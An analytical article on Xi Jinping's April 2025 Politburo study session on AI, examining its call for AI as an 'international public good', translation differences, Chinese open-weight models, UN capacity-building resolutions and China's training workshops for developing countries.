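# The Chinese Politburo's 2025 AI study session: international cooperation and the Global South

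## What did Xi Jinping tell the Politburo about AI and other countries in April 2025?

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the party's Politburo that artificial intelligence can be an "international public good" and that China should help Global South countries strengthen their technological capabilities. "Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and China counts itself among them. The remarks take up three sentences at the end of an official summary that is mostly about China's own chips, industry and regulation. China had been making a similar offer abroad since 2023, and in July 2026, 29 countries founded a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, which China had proposed.

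### The Politburo and its study sessions

The Politburo, led by Xi, consists of about two dozen of the party's top leaders. It usually meets once a month to discuss policy. Since December 2002, when Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao began the practice, it has also held "collective study sessions" (集体学习), each on a single subject. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) gives the standard timetable as about 80 minutes of lecture by an outside expert, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary.

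Accounts of who picks the subject rest partly on inference. Politburo members can propose topics from their own policy fields, and party offices and commissions can submit others. The Central Policy Research Office, the party's in-house policy staff, manages the selection. Gore presumes that the general secretary makes the final decision, as does Hart (2021) in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*. Hart adds that Xi chairs many of the commissions that propose topics, so his preferences can shape the proposals as well as the final decision.

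Each two-hour study session takes elaborate preparation. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu, 2007) describes the process under Hu Jintao. A ministry assembled a research team, which usually had three months to write the lecture. The Policy Research Office and the party's General Office then checked and approved the text. The speaker went through two or three full rehearsals, where officials commented even on volume, tone and pace. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, recalled that his 45-minute talk took four months and several mock seminars to prepare. The procedure may have changed since then, but if lectures are still vetted in a similar way, they are unlikely to surprise the Politburo.

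Under Xi, the closing remarks have become the most important part of the sessions. Gore finds that Xi regularly uses them to deliver an authoritative policy statement on the day's subject, which official media then spread, and he calls the sessions under Xi "akin to a political charade". Lower officials still treat the remarks as guidance. Hart notes that when two Chinese regulators issued guidelines on blockchain in June 2021, they referred to Xi's speech at an October 2019 study session. According to Lu, General Office staff made a similar point to Chinese reporters in Hu's time, saying the sessions did more to get policy carried out than to improve how it was made.

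Outsiders see almost none of this directly and rely on the readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua publishes afterwards. Gore calls these releases "sanitised". Xinhua gives the topic, the lecturer and selected parts of the general secretary's remarks, and leaves out the discussion. The party occasionally publishes a whole speech later. It published Xi's November 2015 remarks on Marxist political economy in August 2020. Xi (2026), *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, a speech on "future industries" from the January 2026 session, appeared in the party journal *Qiushi* within months. The party does not appear to have released the April 2025 speech in full, so every analysis of it rests on a summary of roughly a thousand Chinese characters.

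### The session of 25 April 2025

The study session's official subject was "strengthening the development and supervision of artificial intelligence" (加强人工智能发展和监管). The session was the current Politburo's twentieth and the second ever on AI, after one in October 2018. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. His lecture is not public. Xinhua reported only that he explained the subject and made "work suggestions", and that the members listened attentively and held a discussion.

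Most of Xi's reported remarks concern China itself, and the international passage comes last. He called for self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software, for using AI across industry, and for support through taxation, government procurement and education. He also spoke of "unprecedented" risks and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

### Three sentences on the rest of the world

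*At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, an online edition from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presents the full Chinese text beside an English translation. Two other English versions differ from each other in ways that affect the meaning. They are *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Xinhua's official *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

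| Chinese phrase | CSET | Xinhua (English) |
|---|---|---|
| 可以是……国际公共产品 | "can be an international public good" | "a global public good" |
| 技术能力建设 | "construction of their technological capabilities" | "technological capacity building" |
| 全球智能鸿沟 | "global intelligence rift" | "global AI divide" |
| 对接协调 | "linkages and collaboration" | "alignment and coordination" |
| 具有广泛共识的 | (omitted) | "consensus-based" |

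Xi began by saying that AI "can be an international public good that benefits humanity" (人工智能可以是造福人类的国际公共产品). The Chinese 可以是, "can be", expresses a possibility. In Xinhua's English version, Xi "highlighted AI as a global public good capable of benefiting the humanity", which presents AI as already a public good and only the benefit as a possibility. The state newspaper's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025) keeps the possibility but replaces "international" with "global" in the phrase "can serve as a global public good".

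ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on China and technology, calls "global" a mistranslation of 国际, which means "between nations", while 全球 means the whole globe taken as one. Xi's drafters could have used 全球, since they used it three times in the next two sentences. But Chinese official media also use 国际公共产品 as a set phrase for what China supplies to the world, so the drafters may have used 国际 out of habit rather than choosing it for this speech.

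The second sentence opens by calling for international cooperation on AI to be carried out "broadly" (广泛开展人工智能国际合作). The Chinese has no grammatical subject and uses the word 要 ("must" or "should"), which is the usual form of an instruction to party and state officials. Foreign governments could read it, but it was not addressed to them. Xi did not name or exclude any partner country.

Xi's next and most specific aim was to "help Global South countries strengthen technological capacity building" (帮助全球南方国家加强技术能力建设). Capacity building is a standard term in development policy for help that lets a country develop and use a technology itself, such as training, equipment, data and shared research, rather than just selling it a finished product. CSET's more literal wording obscures Xi's use of the standard term. The readout contains no details about which of these forms of help he had in mind.

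The help is meant to make "China's contribution" to closing the 智能鸿沟, the gap between countries that have AI technology and skills and those that lack them. Translators disagree on the term because 智能 means "intelligence" but is also short for "artificial intelligence" in Chinese. Xinhua's "AI divide" is the clearest translation, since English readers could take "intelligence rift" to mean a dispute between spy agencies.

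In the third sentence, Xi moved from aid to rules, saying China should encourage "all parties" (各方) to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Development strategies are national plans for AI. Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or undergo the same tests. The verb 对接, literally "to dock", is common in Chinese diplomacy for fitting one country's plans to another's. The text does not specify whose standards the others would align with, which has some commercial importance for China as a technology exporter.

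The last clause calls for forming "at an early date" a global governance framework and standards "with broad consensus" (早日形成具有广泛共识的全球治理框架和标准规范). CSET's translation lacks the words about consensus, so its readers will learn that Xi wants global rules soon but miss the condition that many countries should accept them. It also lacks Xi's admission that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. Xinhua's "consensus-based" is slightly too strong, since consensus in diplomatic English usually means that no state objects, and 广泛共识 is looser. Xi did not mention a forum for developing the framework. China proposed a new organisation three months later.

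### How much of this was new

ChinaTalk describes the discussion of international engagement as a "wholly novel component" of the 2025 readout. That claim can be checked against the readout of the earlier AI session, held on 31 October 2018, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in full. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at that session, and the readout already contains much of the domestic programme: basic research, Chinese control of core technologies, the advantages of plentiful data and a huge market, and AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable".

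The 2025 text hardly mentions other countries. Xi said that AI was affecting the structure of international politics and economics, and that developing it faster would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He wanted China to be among the leaders in AI theory. The text has no sentences on cooperation, developing countries, or international rules or standards. A comparison with the 2018 text therefore shows that ChinaTalk is right.

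The claim holds for Xinhua's readouts, but these are selective, so the Politburo may have discussed cooperation in 2018 without the public hearing of it. The idea was also not new to Chinese policy. Kevin Neville, a researcher who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the April session, points out that China's 2017 national AI plan included international cooperation among its goals. China also included help for developing countries in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles it issued in October 2023, and in a UN resolution on capacity building that it sponsored in 2024.

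Later coverage in official media is consistent with this. China News Service's *习言道｜谈人工智能，习近平用了一句中国古语* (2026), a review of Xi's thinking on AI, cites the April 2025 session only for the instruction to "firmly grasp the initiative" in AI development and governance, and cites the 2023 Initiative for China's role as a provider of international public goods. In April 2025, the party leadership's own guidance on AI newly included an offer that China had previously made through diplomacy.

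Xi also kept the older theme of competition. In 2018 he wanted "the initiative" (主动权) in a scientific and technological race, and in 2025 he wanted it in "development and governance", so China now also aimed to be ahead in writing the rules.

### Spring 2025, and what a readout can prove

The session fell at a crowded moment. In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the usual cost, and had let anyone download and run them. The United States had by then restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years. A further set of American rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, was due to take effect in May. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum that it would give Washington a veto over where advanced AI could be developed and deployed, which made it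 a matter for third countries too. (The Trump administration dropped it within weeks.)

The same administration had announced in January that it would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in early April it had imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. On the day of the study session, the Politburo also met to discuss the economy and, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), called for contingency plans against external shocks and for "safeguarding multilateralism".

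The final paragraph may be a response to all this. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by its "prominent billing" and called it a safe bet that the theme would persist in Chinese AI policy while the United States retreated from international leadership. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was the obvious reason for holding the session, and preparations begun in January would have ended in April. If that timing is right, the tariffs came too late to have prompted the choice of subject, but they could still have influenced Xi's remarks. The party does not publish its reasons, so these explanations are only plausible.

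How prominent other countries were in Xi's speech is also debatable. Xinhua devotes one of its six paragraphs on the speech to them, but mentions them in neither the headline nor the opening summary, where it puts what matters most. Both are about self-reliance, practical application and the "healthy and orderly" development of AI in China.

A readout is good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to repeat and act on. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made this one compulsory political study for staff and students in May. A readout is much weaker evidence that policy has changed. ChinaTalk regards the sessions as moments when existing policy takes firm shape, and Lu warned in 2007 that their effects tend to be "indirect, slow to materialize, and hard to measure". The text published in April 2025 specifies no sum of money, programme, recipient or deadline for help to the Global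 South.

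## What does it mean to call AI an international public good?

In economics, a public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four possible combinations of having or lacking these properties. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each combination and, for three of them, the part of AI that comes closest.

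| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve; computing power | Club good: a satellite network; a model sold as a service |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate; published model weights |

Xi used the term more loosely, but the strict definition is still useful because it separates what China can share while losing almost nothing from what it would have to give up.

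### Model weights, hosted models and chips

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone may download and run. The Chinese term for such models, *kai yuan*, means "open source", but The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* points out that specialists prefer "open-weight" because the developers withhold core information such as the training data.

Published weights come close to being a true public good. Copying the file takes nothing from anyone who already has it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Licences can still exclude some users. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, which covers a large Chinese model released in July 2026, lets anyone use, copy and modify the weights free of charge. However, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20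 million over any 12 months. A university that runs the model only for its own staff needs no such agreement. Developers can also stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief, finds that Chinese government support has played a substantial part in open-weight development but is not guaranteed to continue.

A model sold as a service runs on the provider's computers, so the provider decides who can use it. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting their software to its models. When the provider has spare capacity, one customer's use doesn't limit anyone else's, but a popular service can become rivalrous. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, reported that demand surged within 48 hours and caused strain.

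Computing power fails both tests. A chip in use for one job is not available for another, and its owner or a government can deny people access, as the United States does with export controls. Blomquist and colleagues put specialised talent and research funding in the same category.

### What it takes to run a free model

Kimi K3 shows how much the private good matters to anyone who wants to use the public one. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The memory needed just to hold them is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes:

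2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes (GB)

AI models usually run on accelerators, specialised chips with their own fast memory. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of this memory, and its newer GB300 has 288 GB.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H200s needed | GB300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (a common training format) | 5,600 GB | 40 | 20 |
| 4 (as released) | 1,400 GB | 10 | 5 |
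| 2.5 (compressed further) | 875 GB | 7 | 4 |

These are minimums. MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, which raises the 4-bit total to about 1,490 GB and the counts to 11 and 6. The model needs more memory for the text it is processing. NVIDIA tested it on eight GB300s.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or part of a word). This greatly reduces computation but does little to reduce the memory required, since the next token may use different parameters. Compression reduces memory use more. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party version, stores most of the weights at about 2.5 bits each and fits on a single server with eight H200s, though compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

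Accelerators of this class have typically sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, not counting electricity, cooling and staff. An institution that cannot afford them can pay a company to host the model, but this turns the public good back into a club good. It can also choose a smaller model. By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 3.5 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop, but it is far less capable.

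### AI's benefits or AI's safety?

Xi's claim was about AI's benefits. A separate but similarly worded claim is that AI *safety* is a public good, because preventing an AI catastrophe protects every country, including those that did nothing to help.

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a global public good at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that malicious use of AI or loss of human control over it could be catastrophic for humanity. It calls for emergency agreements between states, for developers to make a detailed safety case before deploying their most capable systems, and for research into how to check those claims. It also asks states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition".

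Blomquist and colleagues explain why markets may supply too little safety. A developer pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and each country is tempted to rely on other countries' efforts.

Sharing AI's benefits and keeping AI safe can conflict. Publishing a model's weights spreads the benefits but leaves the developer with little control over how people use the model. The Venice statement calls for developers to monitor advanced systems after release, which is much harder once thousands of people have copies.

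Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in DigiChina's forum that Xi's phrase was "directly borrowed" from international statements on AI safety, such as the Venice statement, and that it offered a narrow but workable route to shared norms. Singer knew the safety debate well, having co-written the paper by Blomquist and colleagues that came out a month before the study session.

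Ideas from the Venice meeting could also plausibly have reached the Politburo through Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the meeting, lists him as a participant, and ChinaTalk reports that he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions. ChinaTalk also credits him as lead author of an earlier report on AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues describe a Chinese report of that name, released in Shanghai in July 2024, as broader than the Venice statement because it covers reliability, fairness and balanced development as well as safety.

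ChinaTalk's anonymous author accepts that this work may have influenced Xi's language but thinks Xi meant something else. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI development, and he raised global governance in the context of capacity building. On this reading, Xi wants compatible rules so that Chinese AI can spread easily and without a backlash. The author also points out that Xi said "international" rather than "global." Nations do not treat all others equally, so a cynic could hear an offer of good terms to countries that work with China, which economists would call a club good.

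The argument from context is stronger. The readout covers AI's risks in a separate paragraph, and the sentence on the public good leads directly into help for the Global South. Premier Li Qiang made the same connection in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he called for AI to be an international public good and reaffirmed China's support for capacity building. The argument from "international" is weaker because the term is a stock phrase. Singer may be right about where Xi's advisers encountered the idea, but other sources were available. Blomquist and colleagues cite another declaration from September 2024, by 21 researchers and policy specialists, that promoted AI itself as a "global public good".

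### Why would China make the offer?

Analysts have explained the passage in at least four overlapping ways. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took it in DigiChina's forum as a sign of China's growing commitment to supporting the Global South with technology and governance knowledge. This development-aid reading is the closest to what Xi said. Xue Lan defends a version of it in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated, citing China's responsibility as a major country. But he also says that the benefits "flow both ways," because Chinese companies can find growth by building infrastructure abroad and applications that other countries develop may be useful in China.

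Other analysts put markets and influence first. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology and infrastructure, and argue that Washington should support American open models in response. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats open models as part of an industrial strategy. Both works advise American policymakers on Chinese strategy in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what Xi intended in April 2025.

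Helen Toner's explanation is that the United States was leaving a space for China to fill. In 2026, Xue similarly saw little reason to expect more from Washington and thought this made Chinese leadership more important. American withdrawal could well explain why the theme was so prominent in 2025, but not where the idea came from, since China had already made a similar offer in 2023, under the previous American administration.

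Kevin Neville sees the phrase as mostly ordinary diplomacy that "fits broader diplomatic efforts". He finds the readout's concern with China's own vulnerabilities more revealing, and compares it to other governments' efforts to protect themselves in an unstable world. His reading explains the stock wording well, but is less helpful in explaining why the 2025 readout had a passage on other countries when the 2018 readout had none.

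The rest of the readout makes pure altruism an unlikely explanation for the offer. In CSET's translation, Xi wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master high-end chips and basic software on its own. Paul Triolo summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". The offer could still be sincere, since governments often give aid that also serves their own interests.

China could probably help other countries most easily by sharing AI models. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so sending them abroad would deepen the shortage at home, whereas weights that a company has already trained cost almost nothing to share. Xi did not mention open source, but ChinaTalk suspects he had something like it in mind, such as developers in Indonesia building on DeepSeek's R1 model. Because sharing weights is so cheap, an offer to do so would not be strong evidence of either great generosity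 or a grand plan. Xi's wish to align other countries' standards and to hold "the initiative" in governance does make markets and influence the likelier motives, though he did not mention exports.

### Who uses Chinese models in developing countries?

Nobody has a complete count, but Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in the RAND report *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, used web traffic estimates from 135 countries to compare visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services from April 2024 to August 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in two months. By August, American services had about 93% of visits, leaving about 7% for Chinese ones. Chinese services passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and those with close ties to China.

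Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses anonymised data from the company's own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. For the second half of 2025, it estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions. Press reports disagree on the national figures. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives 11–14% for several African countries, including Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, while *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and does not fully describe the sample of users behind its data.

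Both studies are weakest on downloadable models, the part of AI that best fits the definition of a public good. Wang and Siler-Evans counted visits to websites, which are hosted services, and missed downloaded models, phone apps and the direct connections that developers use. They think omitting downloads probably understates the Chinese share, since most leading American models cannot be downloaded. More recent figures cover developers but not countries. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers get access to hundreds of models.

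The evidence on why people choose Chinese models slightly favours the markets reading. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's adoption to its free chatbot, its open licence and its promotion in Africa with partners such as the telecoms company Huawei. According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. It also did well where American services face restrictions, as in Cuba and Iran. Chinese companies were filling a gap there, but that gap existed before the retreat Toner described.

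Official diplomacy seems to have mattered less. Wang and Siler-Evans found that China announced AI cooperation with more countries than the United States did, and earlier, but they doubt that diplomacy affects which chatbot ordinary people use. They also doubt that price matters much, because most users stay on free versions. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's emphasis on cost, although a free service may still attract people who have no credit card. None of this shows what Xi intended, since a successful aid policy would also put cheap Chinese models into poor countries.

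The gap that Xi wanted to help close has grown. Microsoft estimates that 13.1% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the first half of 2025, against 22.9% in the richer "Global North". By the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the figures were 15.4% and 27.5%, and the difference had widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points.

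## What had China already proposed, and what help has followed?

By April 2025, Chinese diplomats had published most of what Xi told the Politburo about other countries. They promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, the only promise in their texts with both a number and a deadline.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, and much of his audience therefore came from the Global South.

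The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), makes eleven proposals. Several would be familiar to Western regulators, such as protecting privacy, preventing discrimination and keeping AI under human control. The more distinctive ones concern relations between states:

- Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws.
- Every state, large or small and whatever its political system, should be equally entitled to develop and use AI.
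- No country should hold others back through exclusive groups, "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
- Developing countries should have a larger voice in AI governance and receive help to close the gap.
- States should discuss, within the UN, setting up an international institution to govern AI.

The words about coercive measures almost certainly refer to the United States, which had tightened its chip export rules the day before Xi spoke.

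The April 2025 readout repeats the Initiative's calls for help for developing countries and for a governance framework and standards with "broad consensus", but it omits sovereignty, equal rights, technological barriers and the UN. The omissions probably reflect the readout's short length and its audience of Chinese officials more than a change of policy. Seventeen days after the study session, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* (Ma, 2025) repeated Xi's call to align strategies, rules and standards, and added that countries should create the framework under the UN.

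Xi's phrase "international public good" is not in the Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists AI as a "global public good" among the Initiative's principles, but the Initiative's text does not include this. The closest passage is a call to make AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". This lends some support to ChinaTalk's guess that Xi had open source in mind in 2025.

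### Two UN resolutions in 2024

China took the part of the Initiative about developing countries to the UN. This led the General Assembly to adopt resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

The resolution encourages developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to train people, share knowledge, and set up AI centres and voluntary joint laboratories. It also encourages them to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse or charge for it. It calls for more financing but does not specify an amount. UN agencies are to study what developing countries need and offer tailored help within their existing budgets. The Secretary-General is to report on those countries' difficulties and make recommendations during the Assembly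 session that began in September 2025.

None of this binds governments. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to states, but it can bind them only on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) contrasts the Assembly's resolutions with those of the Security Council, which can be legally binding. The wording is also soft, as the Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act. Its most definite instruction, the request for a report, is to the UN Secretary-General.

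Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 28 sponsors of the original draft. They included Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia but no Western country. By China's count, 143 of the UN's 193 members eventually sponsored the resolution. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, which means that no government objected strongly enough to call for a vote, not that all 193 actively supported it.

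The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution, 78/265, three months earlier.

| | 78/265 | 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted without a vote | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | 143 |
| Main subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Capacity building in developing countries |
| Characteristic request | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
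| Binding on states | No | No |

The two texts overlap a good deal. The first decision listed in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an online copy of the American draft, is to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", and the Chinese text's list begins with the same commitment. The Chinese text also uses most of the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights, but omits the words "privacy preserving".

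The two resolutions differ mainly in emphasis. The American resolution also supports training, funding and technology transfer for developing countries, but its longest paragraph, with 17 sub-points, is mostly about safeguards such as risk monitoring, content labelling and protection against bias. The Chinese resolution has much less about safeguards and more about who should help whom. Neither sets up a mechanism for governing AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal commentary, points out that the American text contains goals and principles but no rules, and no process for drafting a treaty.

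The United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions. American diplomats had worked since December 2023 to win China's support, according to Axios, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that China became a co-sponsor of the American resolution "at the last minute". In July the United States backed the Chinese resolution. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary.

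At the same press briefing, Fu criticized a proposed American rule to restrict and monitor investment in Chinese AI and chips. He said such actions did not foster the inclusive business environment that the new resolution called for. China could therefore use the resolution's mild language, which Washington had accepted, against American restrictions.

### The Action Plan and the Group of Friends

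In late September 2024, at a UN meeting in New York, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, China's own plan for carrying out the resolution. The plan has ten actions in five areas. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) gives the main points.

On infrastructure, Wang said China was "ready to work with other countries" to develop AI and digital networks. He offered cooperation on developing and applying models, a platform for capacity building, and open-source communities. China would also help build language resources and data infrastructure, and share its methods for testing and regulating AI. These offers had no budgets, dates or named recipients. Wang gave a figure only for training, with ten workshops and seminars planned by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

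Some of Xi's later wording also comes from this speech. Wang called AI "a common asset of humanity", which is close to calling it an international public good, and proposed to "synergize AI strategies" with other countries.

Wang also proposed a "group of friends" for AI capacity building. Such groups are informal circles of UN delegations with a shared interest, normally without a budget or any power to make decisions for the UN. China and Zambia launched theirs on 3 December 2024 (United Nations, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, 2024). Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, but attending did not make a country a member.

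The Group has mostly arranged discussions. In April 2025 China and Zambia sent UN members a questionnaire about what they wanted from the Group. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025), delivered at a Group event in early May, Fu called the replies "very encouraging" but gave no details. The organisers' summary of a May event, which the United Nations (2025) hosts online, repeats Xi's April sentences about the public good and the AI divide almost word for word, so Chinese diplomats were evidently working from the readout.

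A year later, more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended a meeting of the Group, according to *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

### The training China has provided

Training is the best-documented part of the plan. The events in the table come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025), CGAIG (2026), the World Internet Conference (2026), Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), and the speeches by Wang and Ma.

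| Date | Event | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | First workshop, Shanghai | Nearly 40 countries |
| May 2025 | Second workshop, Tsinghua University, Beijing | Nearly 40 countries and regional organisations |
| October 2025 | Third workshop, East China Normal University, Shanghai | 20 countries |
| April 2026 | Science ministry course, Shanghai | 21 people from 12 countries |
| April 2026 | World Internet Conference course, Hong Kong | Nearly 40 people from 16 countries and regions, including mainland China and Hong Kong |
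| September 2026 | Workshop, Peking University, Beijing | 37 countries |

China had held three workshops by October 2025, and had promised ten workshops and seminars by December. It may still have kept its promise, because other ministries and universities could have held seminars that counted towards the ten. Official counts are also inconsistent. On 6 May 2025 Fu said that China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, but the official "second workshop" opened in Beijing six days later. He may have included an earlier Beijing event outside the numbered series, or counted the coming workshop in advance.

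Fewer figures are available for the number of people trained than for the number of countries involved. Fu said more than 180 people attended his two seminars, and the two courses in April 2026 add about 60, for a documented total of roughly 240. The true total must be higher, since at least two of the other workshops have no published headcount. In July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, or 1,000 a year, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).

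The workshops are short and seem designed mainly to introduce officials to Chinese AI. The third lasted six days and combined teaching with cultural activities and visits to robotics centres, universities and hospitals. At the second, participants met Chinese experts and toured leading AI companies.

According to CGAIG, the science ministry's two-week course in April 2026 had 18 lecturers, who covered subjects such as AI in steelmaking, health care and seismic exploration. Employees of ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO and the AI developer MiniMax spoke about applications, business models and markets. An associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism discussed AI and China's "governance model", and an official from a state standards institute introduced Chinese work on AI standards. CGAIG doesn't mention participants building or running a model.

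This programme fits both the view that Xi's offer is development aid and the view that it is meant to win markets and influence. An engineer from Kenya or Pakistan could learn something useful about medical robots, while Chinese companies and standards bodies got to present their work to possible customers.

These official accounts contain much less about the plan's other areas. They mention no joint laboratory opened under the plan, no computing facility built by China for another country, and no sum of money China has spent. Such projects may exist under other programmes, but there is no published total by which to judge them.

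China released a progress report on the plan in October 2026. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on the report but gives no figures for people trained, facilities or spending. Guo said that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". A week of lectures can help an official write an AI strategy or choose a supplier, but independent development also needs engineers and computing power.

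### What recipients and outsiders think

Participants quoted in Chinese media are enthusiastic. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry told the Shanghai government's reporters in October 2025 that three workshops in 15 months was "remarkably fast" and that China's offer was "not just talk". John Nusu Nwamanzi, a Kenyan official, told China Daily that he hoped to bring back ideas for his country's science and economy. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster, reported that Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, had praised China's leadership.

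These opinions deserve some weight, especially Saleh's, since he had visited China that May and chose to return. But all three men were speaking to their host's official media, and Milambo co-chairs the Group of Friends. None of the reports quotes a dissatisfied participant. The closest to a complaint is in CGAIG's account of the Group's May 2026 meeting, where delegates praised its work but hoped it would "adopt practical measures". After 17 months of meetings, that may have been a polite request for something more concrete.

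Outside sources confirm the programme's existence better than its results. By China's account, the UN Secretariat co-hosted the first workshop and the UN's digital technology office sent experts to the second, so UN staff had some direct knowledge of the training. But no independent evaluation appears to have tested whether participants learned usable skills or whether their governments did anything differently afterwards.

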